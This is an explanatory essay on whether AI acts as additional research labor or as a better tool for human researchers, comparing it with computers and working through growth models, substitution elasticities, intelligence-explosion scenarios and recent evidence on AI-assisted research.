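# Does AI add researchers, or only better tools for them? The comparison with computers and software

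## The argument and the economic terms it uses

Economists trace most long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, meaning designs, methods and knowledge that let the same people and machines produce more. Research and development (R&D) is the organized search for such ideas, and it uses two kinds of input. Research labor is work that moves a project forward and that only people could do before artificial intelligence (AI), such as choosing a question or making sense of a strange result. Research capital is equipment, from microscopes to computers and software. AI is software, but some of it now does work that scientists used to do themselves. Predicting its effect on science requires deciding whether it is more like a larger research staff or a better set of instruments, and people usually argue about this by comparing AI with the computer.

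Computing power per dollar has risen by many orders of magnitude since the 1940s, yet US growth has barely responded. Computations per second rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970 alone, according to estimates by the economist William Nordhaus cited in Aldighieri and Malpassi's *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, starting long before electronic computers, and adds that 100 million times more transistors on the desk have not made anyone 100 million times more productive. The one visible burst came in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. That burst then faded, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recalls in an argument summarised in in.gr's *Ξεχάστε το επόμενο «μπαμ» παραγωγικότητας* (2026). Mint's *The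 AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1.9 percent for 2025, close to the long-run average.

Sceptics draw a simple lesson from this. If so large an improvement in one research tool left so little trace in the growth figures, another tool should not change much either. The reply to them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers were capital that complemented researchers. They made researchers more productive but could not take their place.
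2. The supply of capable researchers limited progress, and that supply could grow only slowly (the "fixed pool").
3. AI can do researchers' own work, so the pool need not stay fixed.
4. The absence of an acceleration in the computer age is therefore weak evidence about AI.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about whether AI adds researchers or only gives them better tools. Besiroglu, a research scientist, says growth was steady over the last century because electricity, chemistry and computers "didn't perfectly substitute for human labor". He thinks AI could, and that the number of workers and inventors could then grow with the economy again. Clancy, an economist, answers that machines have taken over mental work before. Offices once employed "human computers", people who calculated by hand, and growth did not change when electronic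 machines replaced them.

The conclusion removes a reason to expect little from AI but gives no reason to expect much. One can also reach it without any of the three premises. In slides for a talk, Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If so, computers contributed a great deal even though the line on the chart is flat. This doesn't give much support to people who expect a boom, since AI might just be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

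### What depends on it

Forecasts of when AI will transform research differ widely depending on how much weight the forecaster gives to the computer's record. Clancy and Besiroglu both estimated the chance that AI able to do most or all of the tasks people do would bring explosive growth, defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated the US economy. If AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. The paper is preliminary and Jones and Tonetti call the simulations speculative, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from whether future automation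 is assumed to follow the historical pattern.

Individuals face a version of the same choice, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told AI researchers in a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Someone who expects AI to replace researchers within a few years may want to make money while their skills are still in demand, but someone who expects AI to amplify researchers, as Narayanan does, should be building skills now.

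Critics have challenged every step of the argument. Clancy's point about human computers is an objection to premise 1: if computers already replaced some research labor, the contrast with AI is a matter of degree. Premise 2, the fixed pool, is open to the objection that something other than people was scarce, perhaps laboratory equipment or firms able to turn inventions into sales. Many economists doubt premise 3. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, assume that human judgment will stay indispensable in research for about the next ten years, which makes AI a tool. Other doubts concern the human time needed to check AI's output and how much research AI does unaided today. Someone who accepts all three premises can still dispute how much growth would speed up, which is a question for growth models.

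### The idea production function

Those models contain an equation called the idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from the research input and the stock of existing ideas. Agrawal and colleagues use a simple form that goes back to the economist Paul Romer:

Ȧ = ω × A × S

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ is what scientists add to it each year, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, Ȧ/A = ω × S. In this equation, if ω is constant, doubling the number of scientists permanently doubles the growth rate.

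Historically, ω has not been constant. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the same identity, in which growth equals research productivity times the effective number of researchers. It measures growth and the number of researchers for a range of industries, products and firms, then divides the first by the second to get research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doublings continued, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 7 percent a year. For the US economy as a whole, the paper found a 41-fold fall since the 1930s. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, described on the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and found the same tendency.

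As the OECD explains, the "effective number of researchers" is total R&D spending divided by a scientist's wage. It is the number of scientists the money could have hired, though the money also buys equipment. This matters a lot for the comparison with AI, because a laboratory that spends a year's salary on a computer has, by this measure, added one researcher. The figures of Bloom and colleagues therefore show that research effort rose steeply while growth did not, but we can't use them to determine whether people or machines were the scarce input, because the measure adds the two together.

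Growth economists now usually write the function so that ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this version:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

A now stands for total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of capital and labor, the usual measure of technological progress. I is the research input. The exponent φ sets how much harder each advance becomes as A rises, and λ sets how quickly returns diminish when more research goes on at once. The long-run effect of research input on TFP depends on the ratio λ/φ, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 0.32 for the United States, using estimates by Bloom and colleagues. If the research input grows by 3 percent a year, TFP eventually grows by about 1 percent a year. A one-time, permanent tenfold increase in the input speeds up growth temporarily and eventually leaves TFP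 about twice as high as it would have been (10 to the power 0.32 is 2.1). After that, growth again depends on how fast the input is growing.

This is the theoretical case for premise 2. If research needs people, and their number cannot grow quickly, then the growth of the research workforce limits long-run economic growth, and better tools raise growth only temporarily. If firms can build a substitute for researchers, as they build machines, that limit no longer applies.

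### Challenges to the falling-productivity finding

Some critics of Bloom and colleagues object to measuring progress by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together. On this view, there is no reason to expect that doubling to take no more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it does not help much with the puzzle, because income growth is also a percentage, and each percentage point now takes more researchers than it used to.

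A more serious challenge came from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), whose *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of R&D input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labor productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. However, the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, fell. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, proposes that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington policy group EIG, applies the result to AI. It argues that if researchers' efficiency was not the problem, attention should move to economy-wide trends, such as the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, or slower growth in the labor supply.

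If Fort and colleagues are right, premise 2 is doubtful, at least as a claim about economic growth. A million AI researchers could produce many more inventions that the economy absorbs no faster than before. But patents are a rough count of ideas. A firm can spread one invention over several filings, so a rise in patents per dollar may partly reflect this practice. Many growth models assume that the pool is fixed, but the finding makes that an open question.

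### Complements and substitutes

Whether cheap computing can make up for scarce researchers depends on how the two combine. An input is a complement to another when it makes the other more valuable, as a microscope does for a biologist. In the extreme case the two are useful only in fixed proportions. With C for computing, L for research labor and R for research output:

R = min(C, L)

Extra computing then adds nothing until someone adds labor. A substitute can take the other input's place in the same work, and in the extreme case only the total matters:

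R = C + L

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy gives an example between the extremes, in which machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. The machines are still good substitutes for the experimenters if a great deal of analysis can make up for a few missing experiments, but not if every discovery needs its own experiment.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs lies between the extremes:

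σ = % change in C/L ÷ % change in (price of L ÷ price of C)

If researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, and laboratories respond with 5 percent more computing per researcher, σ is 0.5. When σ is below one, a shortage of either input caps output, however plentiful the other is, whereas above one, output can grow without limit by adding only one input. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate that σ between capital and labor is 0.4 to 0.5. His estimate is for production in general, and research may differ.

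Early university computers offer some direct evidence about research. Aldighieri and Malpassi collected installation records for 184 US universities and compared subjects that had relied on hand or mechanical calculation before 1945 with subjects that had not. After a computer arrived, publications rose by about 31 percent in the most calculation-heavy subfields of the physical and social sciences and about 17 percent in the least calculation-heavy. Citations per paper rose by 51 percent and 24 percent. They conclude that a lack of computation, rather than a lack of ideas, had been holding the calculation-heavy subjects back. The gains are small next to the increase in computing speed, as one would expect from a complement that soon runs into some other limit. They also count a little against premise 2, because the scarce input in these fields was, for a while, a machine.

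### A worked example

Take a research sector with equal weights on computing and labor and an elasticity of 0.5. Its output is

R = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

and it starts from C = 1 and L = 1, with one human researcher.

| Computing (C) | Research labor (L) | Output (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 |

A thousandfold increase in computing doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold. No amount of further computing can push R past 2 while L stays at 1. Adding nine AI researchers, so that L is 10, raises output to about 20. The same nine would have achieved little when computing was scarce, as the fourth row shows. In this example, the cheap computing of the past seventy years adds much more to output once there are more researchers to use it.

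The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At σ = 2, the thousandfold increase in computing would by itself have raised output about 266-fold, and it is hard to see how a rise that large could be absent from the growth figures. The computer's record therefore fits a low elasticity much better than a high one. Even the twentyfold gain raises TFP by much less than twentyfold. With λ/φ at 0.32 in the idea production function, a permanent twentyfold rise in research input eventually makes TFP about 2.6 times as high as it would have been, and a doubling makes it about 25 percent higher.

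The example also assumes the point in dispute by counting AI in L. It treats each of the nine systems as a full researcher, equal to the human in every part of the job. Someone who regards AI as a better instrument would count it in C, and then R stays at 2 however good the AI becomes. The formula does not determine which choice is right. If AI takes over some of a researcher's work and leaves the rest to people, it fits neither L nor C, and the gain depends on how much work is left and how slowly people do it.

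## The case that AI adds research labor

People who count AI as research labor usually start with how the supply of researchers grows, then turn to what AI can do. Erdil and Besiroglu describe AI as an "accumulable substitute for human labor". An input is accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing part of its output, as it does with factories. Human workers are not accumulable in this sense, because their number depends on births, migration and schooling. Computers have always been accumulable, but for most of their history they did little research without a person. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people were "highly complementary to computers" because they had mental abilities that computers lacked. AI already has some of those abilities. If it acquires the rest, people can buy research labor the way they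 buy machines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the photocopier to show how ordinary tools differ from AI that could do research itself. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, saved researchers trips to the library. It must also have helped Xerox's own engineers design the next copier. But a better copier made those engineers only slightly faster, so the feedback died out almost at once. A system that could do an engineer's whole job would feed back much more strongly, because every improvement in it would be like hiring more engineers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this loop could die out too, if each generation of automated researchers found smaller improvements than the one before.

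### The slow supply of people

In a second essay, *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion, autumn 2026), Smith gives several reasons why the number of good scientists grows slowly. Scientists take decades to train, and then need more years to reach the frontier of their field. Economists call this the "burden of knowledge", and it grows as knowledge accumulates. Low birth rates also mean fewer future scientists.

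Talent also limits research growth. The most able people tend to go into research first, so a country that expands its research workforce has to recruit less able people. Smith quotes a 2024 paper by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who estimated that this process has lowered the average ability of US researchers by between 37 and 53 percent. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in research productivity to it. But halving ability would only halve productivity, while Bloom and colleagues measured a 41-fold fall for the whole economy, so most of the decline remains unexplained. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more of them does not lower average quality in the way that adding people does.

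MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million working researchers and that the effective research workforce grows by no more than 4 percent a year. In the long run, that rate is limited by world population growth, which is about 1 percent a year and slowing.

### Copying a trained model

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years, because models keep getting larger.

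Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, popularised this idea with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the original passage, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, millions of copies of an AI model absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei predicted in January 2026 that computing clusters would be able to run millions of copies by about 2027, and compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. He sells the systems he is describing, and sceptics dispute the level of ability that the word "genius" assumes, but the number of copies is much less controversial.

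Smith gives the example of OpenAI researchers who used thousands of AI agents to analyze a dataset showing how disrupting individual genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Each agent took one gene disruption, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI estimated that people would need months to a year to do the same analysis one disruption at a time. The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and uncovered new leads, though the proposed mechanisms still need to be tested in experiments. The task was unusually well suited to running many copies of an AI because it split into thousands of independent pieces.

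Many research problems can't easily be divided among many researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. They take this to suggest that raising the ability of AI researchers could be worth more than raising their number. It also means that a million copies of a mediocre researcher may not be worth much, so the copying argument depends on the copies being good as well as numerous.

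### Paying for research labor with output

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated what an AI worker might cost. One best guess is that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of hardware delivered about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, so matching one brain would take about $15,000 of hardware. At that price, in their simplest model, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. The estimate makes the large assumption that AI software will become as efficient as the brain. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge today's models to be very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people at learning, although that comparison is about training a model, not running it.

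The price is also falling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, combines three trends. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in about 15 months, while the research effort behind Moore's Law has taken since the early 1970s to grow that much. If a copy of an AI counts as a researcher, AI could quite easily add research effort faster than research productivity falls.

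Genewein and colleagues add that after a decade of tenfold annual growth, each AI instance running today could become more instances than there are people alive. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They also caution that some of this computing might not become research labor, because more advanced models may each need much more of it and companies may use the extra for training and simulations.

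Smith describes a loop in which AI researchers make discoveries, the discoveries raise output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* derives the condition under which such loops would make growth keep accelerating.

Two recent papers on AI research build this view into their equations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a fixed number of human researchers beside a fixed stock of chips that run copies of an AI model, and some research tasks are open only to people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines

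effective AI labor = C^γ × K

where K is the computing used to run models, C is their capability and γ is the return to better models relative to more copies. In this formula, twice as many chips means twice as much labor.

Neither paper gives an argument that AI is labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only the conditions under which AI thinking can substitute for human thinking. It leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments, which it describes as possibly a strong complement to their labor. So a chip counts as labor while it runs an AI researcher and as capital while it runs that researcher's experiment.

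### Systems that can do the whole job

The argument is strongest for a system that leaves nothing for people to do. Eth and Davidson call such a system ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". It can do every task involved in AI research and development, and could replace any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. A system that did 95 percent of the tasks would not qualify. People would concentrate on the remaining 5 percent, and their number would still limit progress until those tasks were automated too. Eth and Davidson expect partial automation to come first and to speed up AI research considerably. Their definition covers only remote work in AI R&D, so an ASARA might still be unable to run a chemistry laboratory.

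They estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do AI software research of some kind, though most don't work on the most advanced systems. They argue that soon after an ASARA exists, its copies could do as much thinking as millions of top researchers. The efficiency of AI software, which now doubles about every six months, might then double every month or two.

Eth and Davidson also consider a less favorable start, in which the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to fix this soon. However, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or five years at the current rate. The faster rate, a doubling every month or two, depends on extra researchers who would not be there yet. Copying could therefore add a great deal of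 research labor but take years to do so.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse turned the argument into a calculation for technology as a whole. They use the idea production function with specific numbers:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is the effective number of researchers, A is TFP and α is a constant. The exponents 0.75 and 2.4 are λ and φ in Erdil and Besiroglu's version, with values that follow Bloom and colleagues. With λ at 0.75, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so a hundredfold increase in their number speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. With φ at 2.4, keeping TFP growth constant takes about nine times as many researchers each time TFP doubles. If the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, TFP grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as normal progress.

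The AI part of the paper's calculation starts when AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. On trends at the time of writing, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, with better software accounting for a factor of 10 and more chips for 2.5. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing because of limits on electrical power, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, because software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the number of chips for running models doubles. After ten years, research effort has risen about ten-million-fold, and the paper finds TFP at around 50 times its starting level, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress.

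That result is somewhat high because it was calculated in yearly steps, which are too coarse when research effort grows this fast. Solving the same equation continuously gives a factor of about 33, or 280 years, instead of one near 50. The table shows the continuous solution for this and other growth rates.

| Growth of research effort per year | Total rise over ten years | TFP after ten years (start = 1) | Years of normal progress |
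|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1.5-fold | 1.13 | 10 |
| 40 percent | 29-fold | 1.4 | 29 |
| Twofold | 1,000-fold | 2.8 | 81 |
| Fivefold | 10-million-fold | 33 | 280 |
| 25-fold | 100-trillion-fold | 3,800 | 660 |

The main claim still holds after the correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow by about 100 percent a year, and the continuous solution gives a slightly higher figure. A fivefold rise is far above either. The claim would also hold if the AI trends slowed somewhat, which matters because few trends last ten years at this speed.

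The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the exponents stay the same. Bloom and colleagues estimated them from a period in which research effort rose roughly twentyfold, and the scenario applies them to a ten-million-fold rise. Duplication could get much worse as researchers run out of things they can usefully do in parallel and have to wait for one another's results. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which growth depends on the logarithm of S. The ten-million-fold rise then gives growth of 19.6 percent a year, about 13 times their baseline of 1.5 percent. This still exceeds the tenfold speed-up they need, but it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that with that added back, the case "no longer seems clear". No economy has tested either version, so a reasonable person could prefer either.

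The calculation also assumes that AI thinking can replace every kind of research effort. Research involves physical experiments, equipment and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that these would slow research, but doubt they would prevent a century of progress from happening in a decade.

Amodei's own forecast is lower than the table's fivefold row. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). The group calls itself "cautiously ambivalent" about such claims.

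### The number of researchers has already multiplied

One objection is that adding researchers has not sped up economic growth in the past, so it is not obvious why adding AI researchers would. Research effort grew by about 4 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, much faster than the population, but economic growth did not accelerate. Goldschlag and Ozimek similarly point out in their essay for EIG that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, a period of weak productivity growth.

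The idea production function can explain why TFP growth stayed flat while the number of researchers rose twentyfold over eight decades. In it, the steady rate of TFP growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on how many there are, so only a faster rise would increase TFP growth. By the same formula, if the research workforce grew only as fast as the population, at 1 percent a year, TFP growth would fall to about 0.3 percent. On this view, the long expansion of research kept growth steady. AI would be different because research effort would grow several-fold each year.

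The reply is consistent with the historical figures, but they cannot confirm it. Research effort has never risen several-fold a year, so the equation is untested under the conditions that matter for AI. The line would also look flat if extra researchers had little effect on growth and something else kept growth steady.

The reply also does not answer Goldschlag and Ozimek's main point. In the equation, every gain in research directly raises TFP, whereas Fort and colleagues attribute the slowdown to something other than research. The EIG essay suggests that one possible cause is large firms using political influence to hold off competitors, an obstacle that more AI researchers would not remove. It cites research finding that market leaders had political ties far more often than their rivals did, and innovated far less.

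## The case that AI is another tool for human researchers

People who see AI as a tool rarely think it is a weak one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and accept that AI could matter as much. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They expect people to stay in control of it and to spend a growing share of their work directing and supervising it. They expect large economic effects to take decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products, which other organizations must then adopt. They intend their view to apply to AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, so later improvements in models do not refute it.

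### Work moves to the remaining tasks

The argument is that AI resembles earlier research technologies. Each took over some tasks, and researchers moved to the tasks it could not do, which then limited the pace of research. AI so far needs people to choose problems, judge results and connect them to what a field already understands. It should therefore raise output per researcher, as computers did, without breaking the long-run trend.

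Jones uses the computer as his example. Computers invert matrices, a routine step in statistics and engineering, very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps weak links, meaning essential tasks that limit total output when they are done slowly. In his view, growth will speed up only when machines do the vast majority of them. He still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, and in his account weak links delay the large gains but don't rule them out.

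Engineers know a simple version of this reasoning as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a project's time gets faster by a factor k, the project as a whole gets faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), an essay about biomedical research, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time. Doing both 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI could make 95 percent of the work 100 times faster, the whole project would run about 17 times faster.

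In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides most cognitive work, including research, into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. By his estimate, each takes roughly a third of the effort, and AI is shortening the execution. Even if execution took no time at all, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.5 times, a welcome gain but one that would happen only once.

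Software engineering is his main evidence. AI now writes most of the code, yet he says employment of software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. The work of deciding and delivering has expanded to fill the time that AI saves. In a September 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan adds that teams whose code comes almost entirely from AI release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is still unclear.

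The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, documented by OpenAI and academic partners, in which research groups used AI agents to repair or rewrite their programs. One new program for checking genetic data cut a run from more than 15 hours to less than 15 minutes. But the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the researchers' effort similarly moved from writing code to checking it.

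These examples support the claim that people move to the tasks that remain. They are weaker evidence that such tasks will always remain, because they cover only a year or two of AI use.

### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), make a separate argument that would apply even if AI did most of the work. The number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. One measure is the age of Nobel-winning discoveries. The share less than 20 years old fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015, which means either that great discoveries have become rarer or that recognition now takes longer.

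One argument is that the growth in papers may itself be partly responsible for slower scientific progress. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. When a field publishes far more than anyone can read, attention goes to work that is already famous, and unusual ideas are more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects. On this argument, using AI to write papers faster would not speed up science, because a shortage of papers is not what slows it down.

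Early data fit this worry. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a 2026 essay on AI and scientific institutions, cites figures from Hao and colleagues showing that scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers and receive almost five times as many citations. Meanwhile, the range of topics under study shrinks by 4.6 percent, and scientists engage with one another's work 22 percent less. Productive scientists may be the first to adopt AI, which could explain part of the individual gains but would less easily explain the narrowing.

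None of the measures of scientific progress is very good. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify as "disruptive" under one of them, which is based on citation patterns. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that progress has clearly slowed relative to the money and people going into science, but that a slowdown in total progress is much less clear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the two describe the language models of July 2025, while forecasts of a century of progress in a decade are about very different future systems.

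The paradox is a reason to doubt that more research labor means faster progress, an assumption behind the previous section's calculations. It does not show that AI is a tool, because if attention is scarce, a million extra researchers would make the problem worse whether they were people or machines. This reason for doubt would be much weaker if AI could also read the extra papers and act on them.

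### Agents and the low-hanging fruit

A newer argument targets the idea that copies of a good model add up to a large research staff. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving a computer program to a robot picking apples. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while people can reach all of it. The share of apples still on the tree is

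share left = λ × e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, and h and a measure how much picking people and robots have done. More robot work shrinks only the first term.

The table illustrates this for a model that can reach 40 percent of the possible improvements to a program. Each run finds 90 percent of the reachable improvements that remain, and people do no work on the program between runs.

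| Work done so far | Share of improvements found |
|---|---|
| One run | 36.0 percent |
| Two runs | 39.6 percent |
| Ten runs | 40.0 percent |
| Ten runs, then one run of a better model that reaches 60 percent | 58.0 percent |

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of professional work. Elsewhere in the same note they put it at around a month, and they call the evidence loose. With either figure, running an agent twice does not give twice the labor, because the second run adds a tenth as much as the first and the next eight together add almost nothing.

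The model also makes the tool view's claim of "no break in the trend" precise. Human effort removes a constant proportion of whatever is left on the tree. When the agents have finished, people continue at the same proportional rate as before, from a better starting point. Each new AI model therefore produces a jump in progress without changing the rate of progress between jumps.

Some of the evidence comes from attempts to train small language models more efficiently. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on one for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a gain of roughly 11 percent. He called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train such a model as fast as possible, a new method that people devised cut the time by 21 percent, while two AI contributions saved about 1 percent each. That comparison is a little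 unfair to the agents, because people had already found many of the easier improvements.

The argument is strongest against the idea of a million AI copies working on one problem, and weaker where there are many separate problems that no one has examined. The agents that analysed thousands of gene disruptions, each taking one, were more like robots sent to different trees. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to people, and it treats the robot's reach as fixed until a better AI arrives. If better AIs arrive often enough, the jumps merge into a faster trend. For runaway growth, Cunningham and Shetty write, each doubling in agents' ability must let them more than double the ability of the next generation.

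Iyer and a co-author, both research assistants, extend the argument to research in general in *Does AI speed up research?* (2026). They divide empirical research into choosing questions, analysing data, running experiments, writing and publishing. They think AI helps least with choosing questions, which they call research taste, and conclude from the apple-picking model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model cannot support that conclusion on its own, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent finds easy. The model would look the same if the obstacle were poor memory or too few chips for experiments.

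There is now some evidence of a break in the trend, at least within AI research. METR found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public report, and critics pointed out that its spending on computing had grown even faster. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but sceptics who predict no acceleration at all now need to account for this finding.

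### Whether the remaining tasks will stay human

The historical argument generalizes from technologies that could never have done the tasks left to researchers. Microscopes could not choose the next specimen, so biologists could safely move to that work. An example from Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) suggests AI may be different. Designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's first effects may be gradual, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies.

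In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities, and that sceptics now have the burden of proof. The second claim goes a little far, because the fact that machines keep taking on new tasks is evidence that they will take on more, but not that they will take on all of them. Still, the tool view does need a reason to think that some tasks will stay human. Narayanan partly grants this. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, later published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he runs with Kapoor, he said the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves.

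#### Judgment

The most common reason given for seeing AI as a tool is that it lacks judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but quickly dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. They also left more than half their budget for AI services unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

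The reply is that these are limits of current models. Narayanan sets them aside in his September note because developers might overcome them soon. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One employee thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

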